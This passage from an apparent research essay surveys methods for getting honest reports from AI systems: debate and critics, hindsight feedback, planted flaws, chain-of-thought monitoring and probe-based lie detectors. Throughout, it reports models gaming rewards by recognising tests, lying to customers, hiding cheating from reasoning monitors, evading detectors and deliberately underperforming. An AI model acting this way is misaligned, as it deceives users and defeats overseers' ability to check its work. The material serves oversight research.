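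In this proof, feedback is "perfect" if the evaluator's most likely verdict matches the most likely fact, given what the system observes, so the evaluator can still be wrong sometimes. The weather evaluator who is wrong on 14 days out of 100 qualifies, as long as the system has only the same report. If the system later gets the satellite picture, answering honestly and simulating the evaluator no longer always give the same answer, even though the weather hasn't changed.

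The damage depends on how often the two goals lead to different answers. The definition requires only one distribution on which the simulator does badly, and a distribution made up entirely of programs with undetectable flaws meets this requirement. If one program in a thousand has such a flaw, the simulator still answers honestly about nearly all the others. The rare failures may still be serious, because these are the programs on which people most need the system's opinion.

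Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, reach a related conclusion in a different way. They assume the system's goal is known and ask how well its past behaviour predicts its choices in a new environment. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the outcome also depends on blood pressure. The AI has correctly learned that 40% of patients have a good outcome with treatment 0 and 60% with treatment 1. It then has to choose treatments for patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by a second drug.

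Two models of the world fit all the earlier data, including how the outcome varied with blood pressure. In one, the new patients have a 20% chance of a good outcome with treatment 0 and 80% with treatment 1. In the other, the chances are 80% and 40%. An observer can't tell which model the system has learned and so can't predict which treatment it will choose. The data do limit the system's estimate of treatment 1's advantage to between −0.4 and 0.8, whereas without data it could be anywhere from −1 to 1.

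Bellot and colleagues show that such bounds are sometimes tight enough to rule out a choice, particularly if the new condition was already common in training. This suggests that training on conditions close to those of deployment helps somewhat, because it makes the system's choices easier to predict even when it can't settle all of them. Bellot and colleagues treat the system's beliefs as uncertain, whereas Lemma 1 assumes accurate beliefs and treats the goal as uncertain, and developers of a real system are uncertain about both.

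### What the impossibility theorem leaves open

The title of Friedl and colleagues' paper, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, is stronger than Theorem 5.2. The theorem is only that training *may* yield a simulator, and it gives no probability. A method that produced an honest system 999 times in 1,000 would still fail to guarantee one.

The argument also depends on the training strategy being indifferent between the honest system and the simulator, meaning that, for all the developers know, its algorithm may output either. The proof shows that honesty and simulation tie, so an indifferent strategy may produce the simulator. The premise of indifference appears in the main text but not in the abstract. According to the abstract, no training strategy based on feedback that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest system.

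Even when feedback depends only on behaviour, the algorithm that uses it can favour one system over another. Two systems that give identical answers in training can have very different parameters, and ordinary training adjusts parameters. The starting point can also affect which system training produces. Suppose developers begin with an honest system and use an algorithm that makes no changes when the reward is already at its maximum. With perfect feedback, the system stays honest, even though the strategy uses only feedback on behaviour. The developers needed an honest system to begin with, but the example still shows that the theorem does not hold without its premise.

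Some of the paper's other assumptions make the evaluator's task easier than it really is. The paper assumes that the evaluator has a correct model of the world and makes mistakes only for lack of information. It also assumes that the system and the developers share the same concepts. Without that assumption, developers may struggle even to say what an honest answer would be. Relaxing these assumptions seems unlikely to help the developers, though it would require a new proof.

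Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to non-agentic systems, including those that only answer questions and might seem to have no goals to misgeneralise. The tie is between two rules for choosing answers, and a system can follow either one whether or not anyone would describe it as having goals.

Economists have methods for getting people to reveal private information, but these methods, like Holmström's contracts, take people's aims as given. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best to bid what the object is worth to them. That incentive depends on the auctioneer giving the winner the object. Developers, however, want a system that reveals what it knows when people simply ask, including after training, when no reward follows the answer.

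### Whether honest reporting is simpler to learn

Learning algorithms usually favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, a tendency known as *inductive bias*. If this bias favours honesty, developers could get honest systems in practice despite Theorem 5.2. Christiano and colleagues considered this possibility in 2021 and thought it plausible at first sight.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes adding a *reporter* to the SmartVault's predictor, which can use the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. One kind of reporter, a *direct translator*, finds the variables in the predictor that correspond to the diamond and reports their values in human terms. Another, a *human simulator*, takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would conclude. The simulator appears to need more machinery,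 because it has to contain a person's whole picture of the world and a way of reasoning with it, while the translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's variables to the person's concepts.

Developers could strengthen this advantage by penalising complexity. Suppose training minimises the share of wrong answers plus λ times the number of parameters in the reporter. With perfect labels, the translator and the simulator have the same error, so the simpler one wins. If a share ε of the labels contains mistakes that the simulator can copy, the translator still wins as long as

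ε < λ(C_sim − C_trans),

where C_sim and C_trans are the numbers of parameters each needs. If λ is one millionth and the simulator needs 10,000 more parameters, honesty survives an error rate of just under 1%. Christiano and colleagues give the existence of such a margin as one reason to study perfect data first, since a method that favours honesty when labels are perfect should tolerate a few errors.

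The report replies that the translator may not be simpler. The size of the human simulator depends on how people think, which stays the same as AI systems grow, while the size of the translator depends on how far the predictor's concepts are from people's, and nothing obvious limits that distance. Suppose the predictor represents a room in terms of low-level physics, and somebody asks how many people are in it. The translator has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, solid objects, and finally people. With enough such layers, imitating a person becomes simpler than translating. According to the report, physics doesn't supply endless layers, but other mismatches could probably have the same effect.

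An appendix makes the argument more exact with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives a step if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The imaginary people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. The predictor tracks every cell.

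To answer a question about an object, the translator must store the object's exact pattern of cells, so the translator's size grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator needs only the people's own rules about how objects behave, which grow more slowly, so it is simpler if the objects are large enough. It can also be faster, because it works with coarse counts while the translator has to check every cell in a pattern.

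Restricting the reporter to one question helps the translator, because it then needs to define only a few concepts, while the simulator still needs most of a person's model of the world. But the same counterexample applies once the predictor is large enough.

Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising computing time instead of complexity. The predictor has already worked out what is happening, and the translator can reuse that work, while the simulator has to reason through the person's picture from scratch. The translator's advantage might increase as predictors grow. However, the training questions may not require much reasoning from the simulator. Very hard questions don't necessarily help either. If the scene contains an encrypted message, for example, neither reporter may be able to say what it means, so the question doesn't favour the translator. They still consider this approach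 more hopeful than the complexity penalty, because a cleverly chosen dataset might give the translator a large enough advantage.

These counterexamples are deliberately pessimistic because Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case. They rejected any method that fails in a plausible situation, however unlikely. Their argument shows that simplicity doesn't guarantee honesty, but not that training usually favours the simulator. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

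Later research on language models gives some support to the optimistic side. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who found that models can estimate whether their own answers are likely to be correct, and that larger models do this better. It also cites Burns and colleagues (2022), who found, without using labelled answers, directions in a model's activations that carry information about truth. If a system already represents the fact in such an accessible form, an honest reporter could be very short.

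But a predictor that has learned a lot about people may represent their likely opinions in an equally accessible form. Christiano and colleagues expect the reporter to reuse the predictor's knowledge of people, and they think this is almost inevitable if developers train the two together. The simulator would then need little machinery of its own, which greatly weakens the original reason for thinking it more complex. Blocking this reuse wouldn't be enough, because the reporter could still learn to model people by itself, and that might be easier than translating a sufficiently unfamiliar predictor.

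## Giving the evaluator access to more variables

An honest system and an evaluation simulator give different answers only where the evaluator is wrong, so developers can try to reduce the evaluator's errors. In the causal influence diagram, this means adding an arrow into the evaluator's node, E. The best arrow to add is Y → E, which lets the evaluator observe Y directly. Most methods add a weaker arrow, such as one from another measurement, a later event or someone else's report. Y then stays latent but becomes easier to infer.

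### More instruments

An extra sensor adds the path Y → M₄ → E. Suppose three sensors report on a yes/no fact, each is right 90% of the time, and the evaluator goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, all three are right 72.9% of the time and exactly two are right another 24.3%, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If they always err together, the majority is right 90% of the time, the same as a single sensor.

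In most real cases, sensors share some errors but not all. Suppose a power fault makes all three sensors wrong 5% of the time, and independent errors bring each sensor's total error rate to 10%. The majority is then right 94.2% of the time. Adding more sensors on the same power supply can't raise this above 95%.

Sensors that share errors agree too often. Three independent sensors should disagree on 27% of readings, but the three with the common power supply disagree on only 14%. Shared errors matter most when the sensors are unanimous. A unanimous reading is wrong about 0.14% of the time if the errors are independent and 5.8% of the time with the power fault, about 40 times as often. A designer who knows each sensor's error rate can calculate the expected rate of disagreement and should suspect shared errors if the sensors disagree less often than that.

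AI evaluators can share errors because they were trained on similar text. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) found that frontier models used as judges often agreed strongly, partly because of their model family and the training data behind it. Accuracy estimates based on this agreement didn't reliably match the official scores.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested panels of three to seven judges. No method of combining AI judges significantly improved accuracy, even as the panels grew. Among human judges, weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion sometimes did harm, because in panels of similar judges, a correct minority gave up its answer more often than an incorrect minority adopted the correct one. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. Recording each judge's verdict before discussion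 therefore seems wise.

Checks that start out independent can also lose their independence during training. Three reviewers may at first miss different flaws in an agent's code, but training rewards the agent for whatever gets past two of them, so flaws that several reviewers miss will become more common. An agent that can access the network carrying all three sensor readings can also falsify them together. Adding a sensor therefore requires keeping it out of the agent's reach.

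### More time

Some facts become visible if the evaluator waits. Delayed feedback adds an outcome, R, and an arrow R → E. R depends on Y and on what people did with the system's answer. However, by the time the engineer learns how easy the code was to maintain, the developers may have replaced the agent that wrote it.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates outcomes instead of waiting for them. After a user talks to a chatbot and makes a decision, a *world model* (here, a language model) predicts what happens next. The evaluator gives a rating only after seeing the predicted consequences.

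They tested this mainly in an artificial shop. A customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot has a table of prices and features that the customer can't see. The customer gets a utility of 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement. For a product that does meet it, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. During training, a large language model served as both the customer and the world model.

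The method is meant to stop the chatbot from being rewarded for raising the customer's hopes. Suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution, but the chatbot claims that one does, and the customer becomes 90% sure of it. If that television is also the cheapest, the customer expects a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. An honest chatbot would leave the customer with a utility of 0, so immediate feedback favours the lie. Once the simulation reveals that the television isn't 8K, the utility from the lie drops to −1, which is below the 0 from honesty.

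Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model don't give the chatbot a reason to mislead, since they don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. But these errors can still lead the evaluator to reward bad advice. If 60% of simulations wrongly show the television with 8K resolution, buying it has an average simulated value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the lie that sells it again earns more reward than honesty. Simulation adds an arrow to E from the world model's output, not from the real outcome, so the developers need to check the world model against real outcomes.

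The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on feedback after simulated outcomes. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after making a decision, and again after buyers learned whether their product met the requirement.

| Feedback used in training | First rating | Second rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
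| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differ, so an evaluator who collected only those couldn't tell which chatbot was misleading its customers. The problem shows up in the fall from 3.74 to 2.65. Developers who already collect immediate ratings could check for such a fall by asking a sample of users again later.

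Hindsight gave no new information to participants who bought nothing, though, so they could not discover whether the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. The shop is also an easy case, because a single fact about the product determines whether the purchase met the requirement. Liang and colleagues expect longer chains of cause and effect to need simulations that adapt to the situation.

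### Critics and debate

An engineer who has every file can still miss a flaw in a fifteen-minute review. A *critic*, usually another AI model, can look for the flaw and report it, which adds an arrow from the critic's report, C, to E. If the critic has records that the evaluator lacks, C can also give the evaluator some of their contents. But the critic could be wrong or misleading, so its reports are most useful when the evaluator can check them. For example, "this program crashes on an empty file" is more useful than "this looks unsafe" because it describes a test the engineer can run in seconds.

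In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks a winner. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes a common test in which both debaters read a text and the judge sees only the transcript of the debate.

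Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate has a smaller advantage when the judge can read the text as well as the debaters. Some of the benefit therefore comes from debaters finding and quoting the relevant passage. This is still useful if the evaluator has no time to read a log of thousands of lines. If the record is short and the developers have it, they should give it to the evaluator directly.

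Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, gave AI debaters relevant sources and asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy, which uses a single AI adviser, left it slightly lower (61.4% before, 60.0% after). When judges started out right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, only 49.3% of them kept the right answer. Each task took about 11 minutes, so collecting many labels through debate would be slow.

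Carro and colleagues used more capable models as debaters, without private sources, to argue about scientific and technical topics that few people know well. About half of the judges began with a correct general belief about the topic and about half with a false one. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it. Judges chose between only two statements, so 57.6% is not far above guessing. When the researchers asked about a different question on the same topic after the debate, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was far from statistically significant.

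Results for AI judges in the same study were mixed. When the researchers didn't give the judges a prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such differences. They let a critic agree or disagree with an answer to a coding or logic problem, and a weaker model then judged the answer. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. The critic improved this score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two.

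In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges did much less checking once they had a critic. The researchers acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions are easy to test before training starts.

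Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. In the successful pairs, the critic lowered the rate at which judges approved wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 points and barely changed how often they rejected right ones. This matches the asymmetry in Arbital's cat pictures, since a critic can prove a program faulty with one failing input but can't prove it sound with any single input.

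Judges may also do better if the two AI systems don't have to argue against each other. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, told two models to find the exact point on which they disagreed and to change their minds if the other model was more convincing. On expert-level questions, weaker judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. But the paper assumes that both models are trying to find the truth. It also proves that if the models usually end up agreeing, the judge's accuracy depends mainly on how accurate they are. An evaluator who approves whatever two systems agree on has little independent evidence to base a reward on.

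Evaluators need a way to share the work of checking long arguments. Suppose an argument that a program is safe has 100 steps, one of which is wrong. An engineer who checks five steps at random finds the error 5% of the time, but if a critic points to the faulty step, the engineer only needs to check that one. A dishonest system might therefore construct an *obfuscated argument*, with an error that even an honest critic can't locate.

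*Prover-estimator debate* is designed for this situation. One system splits a claim into smaller claims, and a second system assigns a probability to each, so the second system can express doubt without finding the exact error. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) reports a theoretical result that an honest debater can then win with about as much computing as a dishonest one if the argument is stable, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion much. An argument that needs all 100 of its steps to hold is not stable. If the steps are independent and the probability of each drops from 100% to 99%, the probability that all of them hold drops to 37%.

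### Training against a judge with a critic

The studies above measured judges without training the debaters against them. Training makes judging harder, because the system can learn which mistakes the judge makes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic helps during such training. A model solved mathematics problems, the same model also criticised the solutions, and a weaker model judged each solution eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

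Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the correct answers. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when there was a critic. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without. A solver trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

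Accuracy also didn't collapse after the peak, which is the more important gain because developers who lack the correct answers can't measure accuracy and so don't know when to stop training. The critic had no information that the judge lacked, only its own ability to work through the problem. Its success is therefore evidence about flaws that an evaluator could find with more work, not about facts missing from the evaluator's records.

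The critic can exploit the judge as well. In early runs, critics wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit also prevented critics from explaining complicated errors. They think critics will probably exploit the judge unless developers add such restrictions. Developers can watch for a critic that wins nearly every case, and for a judge whose verdicts become less accurate on a small set of problems with known answers.

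A weaker judge was exploited sooner, but giving the solver a second turn to answer the critic made up for this. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from such rebuttals when they measured judges without training. Developers may therefore need rebuttals in training even if a single critique is enough to label a fixed set of answers.

### Environments with known facts

Developers can know a fact without measuring it if they decide it themselves. For example, if they plant a security flaw in a program, they know it is there, which adds the arrow Y → E to the diagram. Liang and colleagues built their shop this way, choosing which televisions have 8K resolution. The main difficulty is building enough realistic cases. The evaluator is then right about each case unless the builders made a mistake.

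The training cases include only flaws that the builders can think of and know how to plant, so a system that finds 95% of them may still miss other kinds. The system may also learn to recognise planted flaws by signs of how the builders made them, and it is often easier to spot a fake than to make a convincing one. Correct labels also don't rule out an evaluation simulator.

Some evidence suggests that training in an artificial world can help outside it. Liang and colleagues tested a model trained only in their shop, using a general set of tests called TrustLLM. Its average score for avoiding invented facts was 0.50, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 after training on immediate feedback. But the tests also have known answers, so they can't show whether the model is honest about things that nobody can check.

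Even a small move away from the training cases can lose part of the benefit. Kenton and colleagues split their mathematics problems randomly into two halves and trained on one. Rewards based on the correct answers produced the most accurate solver on the other half, but also a larger gap between reward on the training problems and reward on new ones than the AI judge did. The two halves came from the same pool, and a real codebase will differ from an artificial one by much more. To detect this kind of failure, developers need some real cases in which somebody has established the facts.

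### A few expensive labels

A specialist who spends days on one program can usually tell whether it is secure, but developers can't afford this for every program. They can pay for specialist review, which adds the arrow Y → E, in a few cases and use cheap labels for the rest. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a budget between correct and cheap labels in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They trained a language model on yes/no questions about text, first with cheap labels from a much smaller model and then with correct labels. They priced correct labels at $1 and cheap ones at 10 cents, so a budget of $257 buys 257 correct labels or 2,570 cheap ones.

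| Budget | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

A small budget buys too few correct labels to teach the model much, and cheap labels add nothing when the budget is large. At budgets in between, cheap labels produce most of the improvement until adding more stops helping, and correct labels then improve the model further. With a budget of $257, buying nine cheap labels for each correct one splits the money about evenly between the two kinds.

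Adding two worked examples to each question raised accuracy at $65 from 70% to 75%. Another method used the first stage of training to find the cases the model was least certain about, then bought correct labels for those. It reached 79% at $257, which is within the margin of error of the basic method. It also requires developers to pause training halfway through to wait for labels.

The dollar thresholds won't carry over to other tasks. Larger models needed fewer correct labels, and the questions resembled text the models had learned from, whereas security flaws may be less familiar to them. Critics now also provide labels of intermediate price and quality, and Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate at lower cost. Mallen and Belrose combined at most two kinds of label, so their results don't show how to divide a budget among three.

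Expensive labels can also reduce the incentive to cheat in cases that nobody checks. The agent in the earlier example earns 0.70 for a repair and 0.95 for code that recognises the tests, so cheating earns 0.25 more. If a specialist inspects a random 5% of the agent's work, always detects this cheating, and never mistakes a repair for it, a penalty of more than 0.25 / 0.05 = 5 makes repair the better option on average. If the specialist detects only 80% of the cheating in the inspected work, the penalty has to exceed 6.25.

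This works only if the agent can't tell in advance which cases the specialist will inspect. If it can, it will learn to do repairs in those cases and cheat in the others. The labels then look good while unlabelled work gets worse. A few surprise inspections, chosen by a different method, can reveal this. Rare, large penalties also make training noisy, so developers may have to inspect more often than the average penalty alone would require.

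### Choosing a method

Developers can use the five questions for marking variables to decide where to begin. If a record exists but the evaluator doesn't have it, the developers should pass it on. For the coding agent, this means giving the engineer the list of edits to the tests, which takes almost no effort. If the engineer has the record but can't interpret it in time, the natural choice is a critic that makes claims the engineer can check. If the record won't exist until later, the developers can wait for the outcomes of a sample of cases, or simulate them. If finding the fact takes a specialist, they can pay for random inspections and plant flaws in other programs.

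Where several methods would work, the designer can compare their costs per wrong reward prevented. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 changes and the engineer unknowingly approves a flaw in 1,000 of them. A critic that costs $1 per change and exposes 60% of those flaws prevents 600 wrong rewards at about $17 each. A specialist who costs $2,000 per change and always finds the flaw prevents one wrong reward for every ten inspections, at $20,000 each. The designer should use the critic for every change because it costs far less per wrong reward prevented, and the specialist for a random few because only those inspections can show whether the critic catches 60% of flaws or 20%.

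Some variables stay latent however much developers spend. The customer will never find out that someone removed the plaque before launch, and nobody can observe what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. Other outcomes could be observed, but waiting for them would be too harmful, as when a plan might cause a disaster. No outside instrument measures what a system believes about its own code, so developers examine its written reasoning and internal states. Even a well-funded evaluator will therefore make some mistakes that a system can learn.

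## Deciding whether feedback may use the model's reasoning and internal states

A system's beliefs are latent for its developers, but two records may contain evidence about them. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and every model has *activations*, the numbers its network computes to produce each word. Developers can let a reading from either record affect the reward, which adds an arrow from the reading to the evaluator's node E. Or they can leave the arrow out and use the reading only to check what the system is doing.

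The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues covers only feedback on behaviour, so it doesn't rule out getting an honest system when feedback also depends on the model's reasoning or internal states. But the system can influence readings of these, just as it can influence a log. The coding agent from earlier sections earns 0.70 for repairing a bug and 0.95 for code that recognises the tests. Suppose its reasoning describes a plan to recognise the tests, and a monitor that finds such plans subtracts 1 from the reward. Cheating openly now earns −0.05, less than the repair, but the same code still earns 0.95 if the reasoning doesn't mention the plan. Training may therefore produce repairs or silent cheating, depending on which the algorithm finds and on whether the agent needs to write the plan down to carry it out. Without the penalty, the agent still cheats but gains nothing by hiding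 the plan, so the developers can see the cheating and fix the tests.

### Written reasoning

Researchers call a model's written reasoning a *chain of thought*, or CoT. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out.

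OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* gives two reasons to expect candid reasoning. Developers train final answers to be helpful and harmless but don't penalise what the model writes beforehand, so the model has no incentive to make its reasoning presentable. Training also favours reasoning that helps the model reach a high-reward answer, so the text should contain thinking that the model uses. The second reason is weaker for easy tasks, since a model that can cheat without written reasoning may write nothing that reveals the cheating.

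OpenAI researchers trained a model on coding tasks with a reward that included a monitor's verdict on whether the model's reasoning showed signs of reward hacking (Baker et al., 2025), as *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts. The model learned to keep cheating without making it obvious in its reasoning. Cundy and Gleave (2025) point out in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that Baker and colleagues used the true facts about cheating only for evaluation. Those facts showed them that the cheating continued. A developer with only the monitor might have mistaken the change in reasoning for an improvement in behaviour.

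Feedback on outputs alone can also change the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* notes that researchers have observed this spillover, and says it plausibly affects monitorability more than a small amount of accidental grading of the reasoning does. One likely reason is that the same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer. If an engineer marks the coding agent down whenever its final report admits a shortcut, training may make admissions less likely everywhere, including in reasoning the engineer never reads. Developers who want to keep the reasoning informative should therefore avoid punishing honest admissions in the output.

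OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026 recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning during reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Even so, reasoning can become less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning, which suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

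The evidence comes mostly from tests in which OpenAI asked Astra to evade monitoring, so it shows what Astra can do rather than what it usually does. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. Still, the model card, as quoted by The Stack, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", and OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

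A network's design can also affect how much of its reasoning people can read. Astra uses a *looped Transformer*, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computing between one written word and the next. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody can read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

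### What probes and activation explainers read

A *probe* is a small classifier that estimates one property from a model's activations. If **h** is the list of activations at some point in the network, the simplest probe computes

p = σ(**w** · **h** + b),

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Developers fit the weights **w** and the constant b to labelled examples, such as true and false statements. They can then apply the probe to new text at almost no cost, because the model has already computed **h**.

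An *activation explainer* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in words or answers questions about them. People can ask it new questions, whereas a probe answers only the question its developers fitted it to. But an explainer's description can be plausible without matching the activations. If people train an explainer by judging its answers, it may end up describing what they expect, like the SmartVault's reporter.

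*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) treats a probe's output as the model's degree of belief, citing Herrmann and Levinstein among others. But Levinstein and Herrmann have questioned whether probes find beliefs at all. A probe that predicts the labels shows that the activations contain information about them, but the model may not use that information. The paper describes a stronger test, which is to change the relevant activations and see whether the output changes accordingly. If it does, the model probably uses the variable that the probe reads.

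Even then, the variable may not be the one the developers wanted. A probe for flaws and a probe for engineers' objections can both fit correct labels, just as an honest system and an evaluation simulator can. Developers can tell the two probes apart by adding, say, 50 programs with planted flaws that engineers missed. A probe for flaws should flag most of these, while a probe for objections should flag none.

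A statement's wording can also affect a probe's output. Cundy and Gleave found that their lie detector worked well on unfamiliar examples but relied partly on syntax, so unusual wording could make it misclassify a statement. This weakness may not matter much when the detector is used only for monitoring, but training against the detector can push the model toward wordings that exploit it.

### Training with a lie detector

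Cundy and Gleave studied when such a search succeeds. They built 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to minors because of a filtering fault, an executive asks whether anything unusual happened lately, and the deceptive answer is that nothing did. The background always contradicts the deceptive answer, so the researchers knew which answers were lies.

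Researchers fitted a probe to 5% of the examples and used it as a lie detector to help label the rest. The simulated labellers preferred a lie to the truth unless the detector flagged it, in which case a more careful reviewer reviewed it. The rewards were 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie.

If the detector catches a share t of lies, and the model can't tell which, an average lie earns

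2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

This is less than 1 whenever t is above one third. A detector that catches 70% of lies should therefore make honesty much more rewarding than lying, since the average lie earns −0.1. But if the model learns which lies the detector misses, it can tell only those and earn 2.

The researchers compared two ways of training an 8-billion-parameter model. GRPO generates several answers to each question and reinforces those that score best, so the model gets direct feedback on which of its own lies work. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from a fixed set of answer pairs and gives the model little chance to explore. The table shows results for three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions.

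| Training method | Lies caught by the detector used in labelling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of deceptive answers rose sharply to more than 85% once the detector caught fewer than about 70 to 75% of lies. With DPO, the share rose gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. So a detector whose detection rate was far above the one-third threshold still failed when the model could explore.

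GRPO also penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point, which in this study was a fairly honest model. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, but with a weak penalty, about 90% of answers were lies that the detector missed, and the answers became increasingly formulaic. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies.

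Some of the success at high detection rates may not carry over to more capable models. GRPO gets its scores from a reward model that learns from the labels, and Cundy and Gleave suggest that theirs was trained on too few undetected lies to learn that such lies get higher scores. A more powerful reward model generally led to more deception at the same detection rate. Larger models learn from fewer examples, so they may need a better detector to stay honest. But lie detectors also tend to improve with model size, so the net effect is unclear. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that the strong drift penalties they used are practical for frontier models.

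The detector read the activations of the original model, not those of the model in training. Because the original model's parameters stay fixed, the model in training can't defeat the detector by changing its own internal representations. It can still change its text, which is how the deceptive models got past the detector. The detector's reading also shows only how the original model represents the answer, so the detector has no access to any new facts the trained model has learned.

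Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, a training method with little exploration, a strong tie to a trusted model, and a separate monitor that plays no part in labelling. All their evidence comes from one dataset with simulated labellers, so the percentages may well differ elsewhere. They also counted only statements that contradict the background, which are easier to identify than misleading omissions.

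### Rewarding an internal feature

Prasad and colleagues used probes to reward a model for correcting its own factual errors. They asked Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, questions that require long factual answers. A more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked the claims with web search, and the researchers fitted probes to its verdicts. One probe finds each factual claim and another estimates the chance that it is false. When that estimate is high, Gemma must keep the claim, withdraw it or correct it.

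Two more probes then grade withdrawals and corrections. The reward is the relevant probe's score multiplied by a judge's ratings for legibility and relevance. Grading a correction this way is about 90 times cheaper than asking Gemini. As in the lie-detector study, the reward probes run on a frozen copy of the original model during training.

The full system, which used the probes to pick the best of 32 candidate corrections each time, produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model, with little or no loss on standard benchmarks. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 13 came from corrections that fixed errors, and 35 came from putting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which improved the text that followed. Without training, the original model made roughly 31% fewer false claims when it used the monitoring probes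 and put its corrections into the answer, so about half the benefit was available from probes that never affected a reward.

This study is better evidence that probes are useful, efficient graders than that they can reward a system for revealing what evaluators can't check. Gemini could look up the claims, so the developers already had a way to check them, and the probes made checking more efficient. To use probes for subtle security flaws, they would first need reliable labels, for example from specialists or from planted flaws.

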